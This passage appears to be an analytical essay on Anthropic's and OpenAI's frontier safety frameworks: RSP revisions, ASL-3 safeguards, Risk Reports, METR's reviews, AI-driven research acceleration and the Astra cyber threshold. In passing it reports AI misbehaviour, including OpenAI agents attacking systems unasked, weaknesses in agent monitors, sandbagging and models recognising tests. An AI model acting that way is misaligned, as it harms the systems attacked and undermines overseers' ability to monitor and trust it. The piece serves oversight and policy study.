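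| Sixfold buffer | Did not design the tests in one area to establish it | Informal estimates instead of a fixed number |

Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. But the new rules are harder to check, because an outsider who knows the dates can see that a test was three days late but cannot easily tell whether an informal estimate was too optimistic.

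Anthropic argues in its defence that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing could not support a precise buffer. The point about the buffer is convincing, because a number that nobody can measure gives false comfort. Anthropic's complaint that the three-month interval led to rushed tests is less convincing, because the company could have hired more testers, or run a short test every three months and a full one every six.

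Version 2.0 did make one rule stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so serious doubt counted against the model. Seven months later, the stricter rule affected the release of Claude Opus 4.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, although it had not shown that the model did.

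The quickest tests for this risk check what a model knows about the relevant science. Uplift trials measure how much the model helps people. Wet-lab trials are slower and more realistic because participants do physical laboratory work.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

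A hypothetical calculation shows how a test can lose its value in this way. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that 99 per cent of dangerous models would pass a knowledge test.

| Share of harmless models that also pass | Chance that the model is dangerous if it passes | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 22% | 2.4% |

Passing a biology test is a strong warning that a model may be dangerous if few harmless models know much biology, but it barely changes the assessor's opinion if most of them do. A failure would still be reassuring, though capable models rarely fail.

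Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial but found the results too ambiguous to settle the question. It also found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An organisation that waits for the best evidence will therefore usually be making decisions about a model it has already replaced.

Given this uncertainty, Anthropic's decision was sound. The safeguards would cost money and block some legitimate questions about biology, but releasing Opus 4 without them could contribute to many deaths if the model was dangerous. Anthropic could also relax the safeguards later, and it planned exemptions for trusted users.

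### What ASL-3 required

In October 2024 Anthropic had published a plan for protecting its models against misuse in four layers:

- controls on who gets access, and on what terms
- classifiers (models that sort text) that check each prompt, and check each answer while the model is still writing it
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model
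- a rapid response to new jailbreaks

To prevent theft of its model weights, Anthropic planned to require approval from more than one person for access and to set traps for intruders, including fake weights.

Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in the same month Anthropic first applied it. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of would-be attackers were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights.

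This reasoning is only partly persuasive. A single thief could put the weights online and give everyone access without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. The probability of this may well be low, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had lowered the standard to meet it.

Anthropic considers ASL-3 a success overall. It found the safeguards feasible at reasonable cost, and some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. It had less success persuading the wider industry and governments to act, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking others to accept costs.

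### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, giving three reasons: the tests were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

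Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows three of the four thresholds in version 3.4. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
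| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which would probably need much stronger security |
| Misaligned systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |

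Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. In the second row, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but recommends a standard that would stop far better-equipped attackers. If other companies and governments do nothing, Anthropic could keep its promises and still fall short of what it considers safe.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they apply only to models that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

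Neither commitment applies in a close race against even one careless competitor. Anthropic gives this same situation as its reason for the rewrite, and says it has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

### The promise to pause

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected strongly to the change, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin similarly said in October that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

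*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

That impression was reasonable, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that central promise, although changing the policy did not break its written terms. Someone who took a job there because of the promise could fairly complain, since a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive.

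The better argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses money and influence that it could have used for safety research. But every developer can say this about the others. If they all believe it, none of them stops, and each can claim that its own contribution to the danger is small.

Anthropic has a partial remedy for this. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company has to publish the comparison and explain what benefits justify continuing. The decision also needs approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Outsiders would therefore see the reasoning, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance could overrule the decision.

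GovAI credits policies of this kind with laying the foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic says these laws require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. That requirement is much weaker than a duty to pause.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 explicitly states. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company delayed the release of a new model by six weeks in November 2026 and limited its use by staff. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety without a binding rule, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a delay threatened its market position.

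### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has relied less on promises to stop and more on publishing its plans and reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, many with dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic reports whether it has met them and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. The company declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The comparison makes the goal fairly demanding, though Anthropic carried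 it out and judged the result itself.

Some other goals were easier. By April, Anthropic had met one that only required it to launch ambitious security projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for those projects. The October Roadmap adds a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

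Risk Reports are more important for reassessment. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on all its publicly available models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a Risk Report also covers the company's safeguards, the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must disclose any departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report, which makes it harder to drop one quietly.

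Each report describes Anthropic as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, readers may by then be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic therefore has to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds above. These triggers replace the fourfold compute trigger, which version 3.4 no longer contains. They fit the risk better than a fixed amount of computing power, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly".

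External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the report's redactions are serious enough to stop outsiders from judging its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they have no vote. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

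Later revisions strengthened some of these checks and weakened others. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, because a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid the most critical ones. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report.

But version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who see a complete report. Anthropic had promised to share it with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises to share it with at least 200 people. The company understandably wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but it relies on these employees to object if the public version is misleading, and they can only do so if they have read the full one. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside organisation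 checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not whether its judgements about risk were right.

### METR's review of the August 2026 report

Anthropic had written a smaller report as practice before the rules required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the pilot, and then part of the first official Risk Report in February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

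The next report, in August, ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

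Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses some of them, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would probably have left these out.

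On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended aims), and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

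Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because a safety assessment based on a model's inability to do serious harm may not hold once a more capable model arrives. An assessment based on sound aims or strong safeguards is more likely to hold for the model's successor. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR's review appeared.

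The review also shows the value of letting outsiders read unpublished material. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Even so, a right to veto reduces the value of outside review, because readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published.

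For its next review, on automated research, METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

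## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

METR's doubt about the July models concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research. Faster AI research affects every other risk assessment because it also improves models' abilities in biology, hacking and deception.

If progress doubles in speed, an ability that used to double every four months doubles every two. It then grows eightfold between half-yearly tests instead of 2.8-fold, so a company has to test twice as often to keep its assessments as current as before. Testing also takes time. METR's latest study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and an ability that doubles every two months would grow about 2.4-fold in that time.

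The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this might make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, and that securing and monitoring them would then matter much more.

### How the wording changed

In March 2025 Anthropic split its existing threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which is roughly the growth of effective compute.

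To meet the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in what AI systems can do, or twice the output from each researcher. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a minor clarification.

The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting the current threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the baseline pace, which is based on the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. This second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling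 and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster only helps up to a point. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

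Software progress means better methods, as opposed to larger training runs. Research compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

| Research labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If computing power stayed fixed, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. The meaning Anthropic chose is therefore much harder to satisfy than the one it rejected.

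The gap probably mattered by mid-2026. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. In Greenblatt's model, doubling researchers' output would raise the pace of progress by only about 50%.

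### What replaced the tests

Anthropic first reported difficulty ruling out the lower of the two 2025 levels when it released Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level either, but acknowledged that the decision depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A model that scores close to full marks on research tasks may still be unable to do a junior researcher's whole job, and the tests can't show how close it is to doing so.

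The policy at that time required a written case for any model that crossed this level, identifying the model's main misalignment risks and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the level. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, and it resembled the decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 before anyone had shown they were necessary.

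Anthropic used broader evidence to judge the threshold itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

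By August the evidence was close to the threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

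Measurements of this kind cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. But the public wording made the question sound settled when it was a close call.

### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a much broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

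The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
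| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

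The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An outsider who tested only released models could reasonably have concluded that progress had sped up less.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

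Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. But because of the redactions, readers can see only the benchmark trends and have to trust METR on the rest.

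Bot Mutiny also reports a gap in the study that secrecy doesn't explain. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

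### Doubts about the speed-up

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more computing power for experiments, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration once this extra research compute is included. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because experiments use computing power separately from final training runs.

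A new technique can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR's results also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they may not apply to more complex work.

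Others doubt that the acceleration will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research, but that a shortage could still do so later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its detailed evidence on this point.

There is good evidence that progress has accelerated, but much weaker evidence that it has done so by a factor of exactly two. The threshold requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so a share of 40 per cent might be enough. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

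### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September, Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

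Embedded evaluators are outsiders with the kind of ongoing access an employee has. They can check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to having them whatever its competitors did.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on AI had called for similar steps across the industry. Even close access can be limited, however. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for the November study.

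OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out a three-week exercise there and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents in July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but that METR has not verified this.

These arrangements let evaluators see problems that a company's own report might leave out. But they depend on the company's goodwill, and METR acknowledged in its November study that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. In the November essay, Amodei also proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. This would largely solve the problem if companies could not choose or dismiss their own evaluators.

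### Meeting the threshold before a model does

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the company's prospectus with the system card for its newest model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
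| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about the pace of research. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, so the threshold is double that, or 20 points a year. Its newest model continues a trend of 18 points a year, which is below the threshold. But its researchers now use that model in their work, and they expect the next one to raise the trend to 24. The company has met the threshold because it expects a doubling, although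 none of its existing models shows one.

Including expectations makes the rule more useful. A benchmark score reflects research that people finished months earlier, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decisions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

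Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic a good reason to be accurate. Shareholders may also welcome the news that a company's research is speeding up, so the admission was not entirely against Anthropic's interest. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What Anthropic had to do

Before version 3.0, Anthropic might have had to pause at this point, but the current policy mainly sets out plans. According to Zinner, they include:

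- recording all critical development work and using AI to search it for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves"
- ambitious research on security
- systematic alignment assessments that examine the inside of a model and try to provoke bad behaviour
- Risk Reports on progress and findings, subject to external review

The policy's two remaining commitments to delay did not clearly apply, because they concern models that cross the threshold and Anthropic had not named any. One also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, yet Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

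### The training delay

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace AI development generally. He rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

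Some reporters described the decision as affecting releases, although the passage on the six weeks concerns only pretraining. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delayed release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing launches separately among Anthropic's voluntary practices.

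The difference matters for this threshold because a company that holds back a finished model can still use it to speed up its own research, whereas postponing pretraining means there is no new model to use.

Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, before using that model for research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan. If a company finished such a model every two months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research about a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait would keep the research one model behind the newest.

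### Is the response too weak?

Six weeks would change the yearly pace only slightly. At twice the old speed, a year brings as much progress as 104 weeks used to. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 would bring as much as 92 weeks used to, or about 1.8 times the old pace. In practice some progress would continue, because staff can keep improving existing models through post-training.

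Critics object to more than the length of the delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company encourages a race by staying ahead. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

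Anthropic's defenders point to what it gave up for its other measures. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the six weeks, because they could last much longer.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real. Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the following weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei's public commitment makes outright deception risky, since an employee could expose it, but the announcement doesn't show what the company would otherwise have done. Embedded evaluators could compare the delay with earlier training schedules. They could also find out where the computing power went by running the check that Anthropic dropped from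 the November study.

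## OpenAI's Astra and the threshold for cyberattack ability

In August 2026, three months before Anthropic announced its training delay, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working attacks on them. OpenAI had decided how to treat such a model years earlier, in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023.

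### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and can be measured. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Three kinds of ability, which OpenAI calls tracked categories, meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

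| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training real help in making known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself |
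| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This requirement applies even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, because a model that can break into well-protected computers could do serious damage from inside the company.

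A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by speeding up AI development to five times its 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is only a doubling of the pace, though the two companies use different baselines.

OpenAI first runs automated tests of a model's abilities. Its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best tools available, since a determined attacker would try to get the same results. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, receives the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as red teaming by experts. The group then recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

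### What changed in April 2025

The second version dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. It made self-improvement a separate category and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories, which cover abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet measure against thresholds. The list also includes sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

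OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In the first version, a model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle the rest through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

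In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. This is a good objection. Manipulation usually works slowly, so it may fail the requirement that harm be immediate, but a country can't easily rerun an election. OpenAI could at least have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons. The timing was also unfortunate, because nine days after publishing the new version, OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update that flattered users. The old category would probably not have stopped that update, which was far below its Critical level.

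The new version also says what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to show this

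The reasoning behind this clause is that attackers will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If a rival's equally capable model helps anyone who asks, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks but still hinder honest users. This argument works only for misuse. If OpenAI's own model might attack other computers without instructions, a rival's weak safeguards don't reduce that danger. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because a company can weaken its safeguards a great deal and still have stronger ones than a rival with almost none. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

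*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but did not say how sure it had to be that they worked, so the post concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. The lack of a stated confidence level mattered more once OpenAI had a Critical model.

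### From hacking contests to real software

Some of the early evidence came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that its models' score on such challenges rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, the latter achieved by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company then began planning as though every new model could reach High.

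A test like this soon stops being useful because scores approach 100 per cent. In three months, the odds of solving a challenge rose nearly ninefold, from about 0.37 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. Another rise of the same size would bring the score only to 96 per cent, and a third would bring it to 99.6 per cent. The contests also use planted flaws, and a model that can find those may still fail against software that professionals have spent years securing.

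In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

The definition of Critical turns on zero-day exploits. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A model with suitable tools is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

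- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened means well protected).
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

OpenAI's High threshold already covers models that automate finding and exploiting security flaws. The Critical threshold differs mostly in how many systems a model can break into, how well protected they are, and how little human help it needs. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model.

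On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and described some of the evidence.

| Test | Result for Astra | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
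| ExploitBench, which asks for exploits of known flaws | 100% | The model may have seen the flaws in training |
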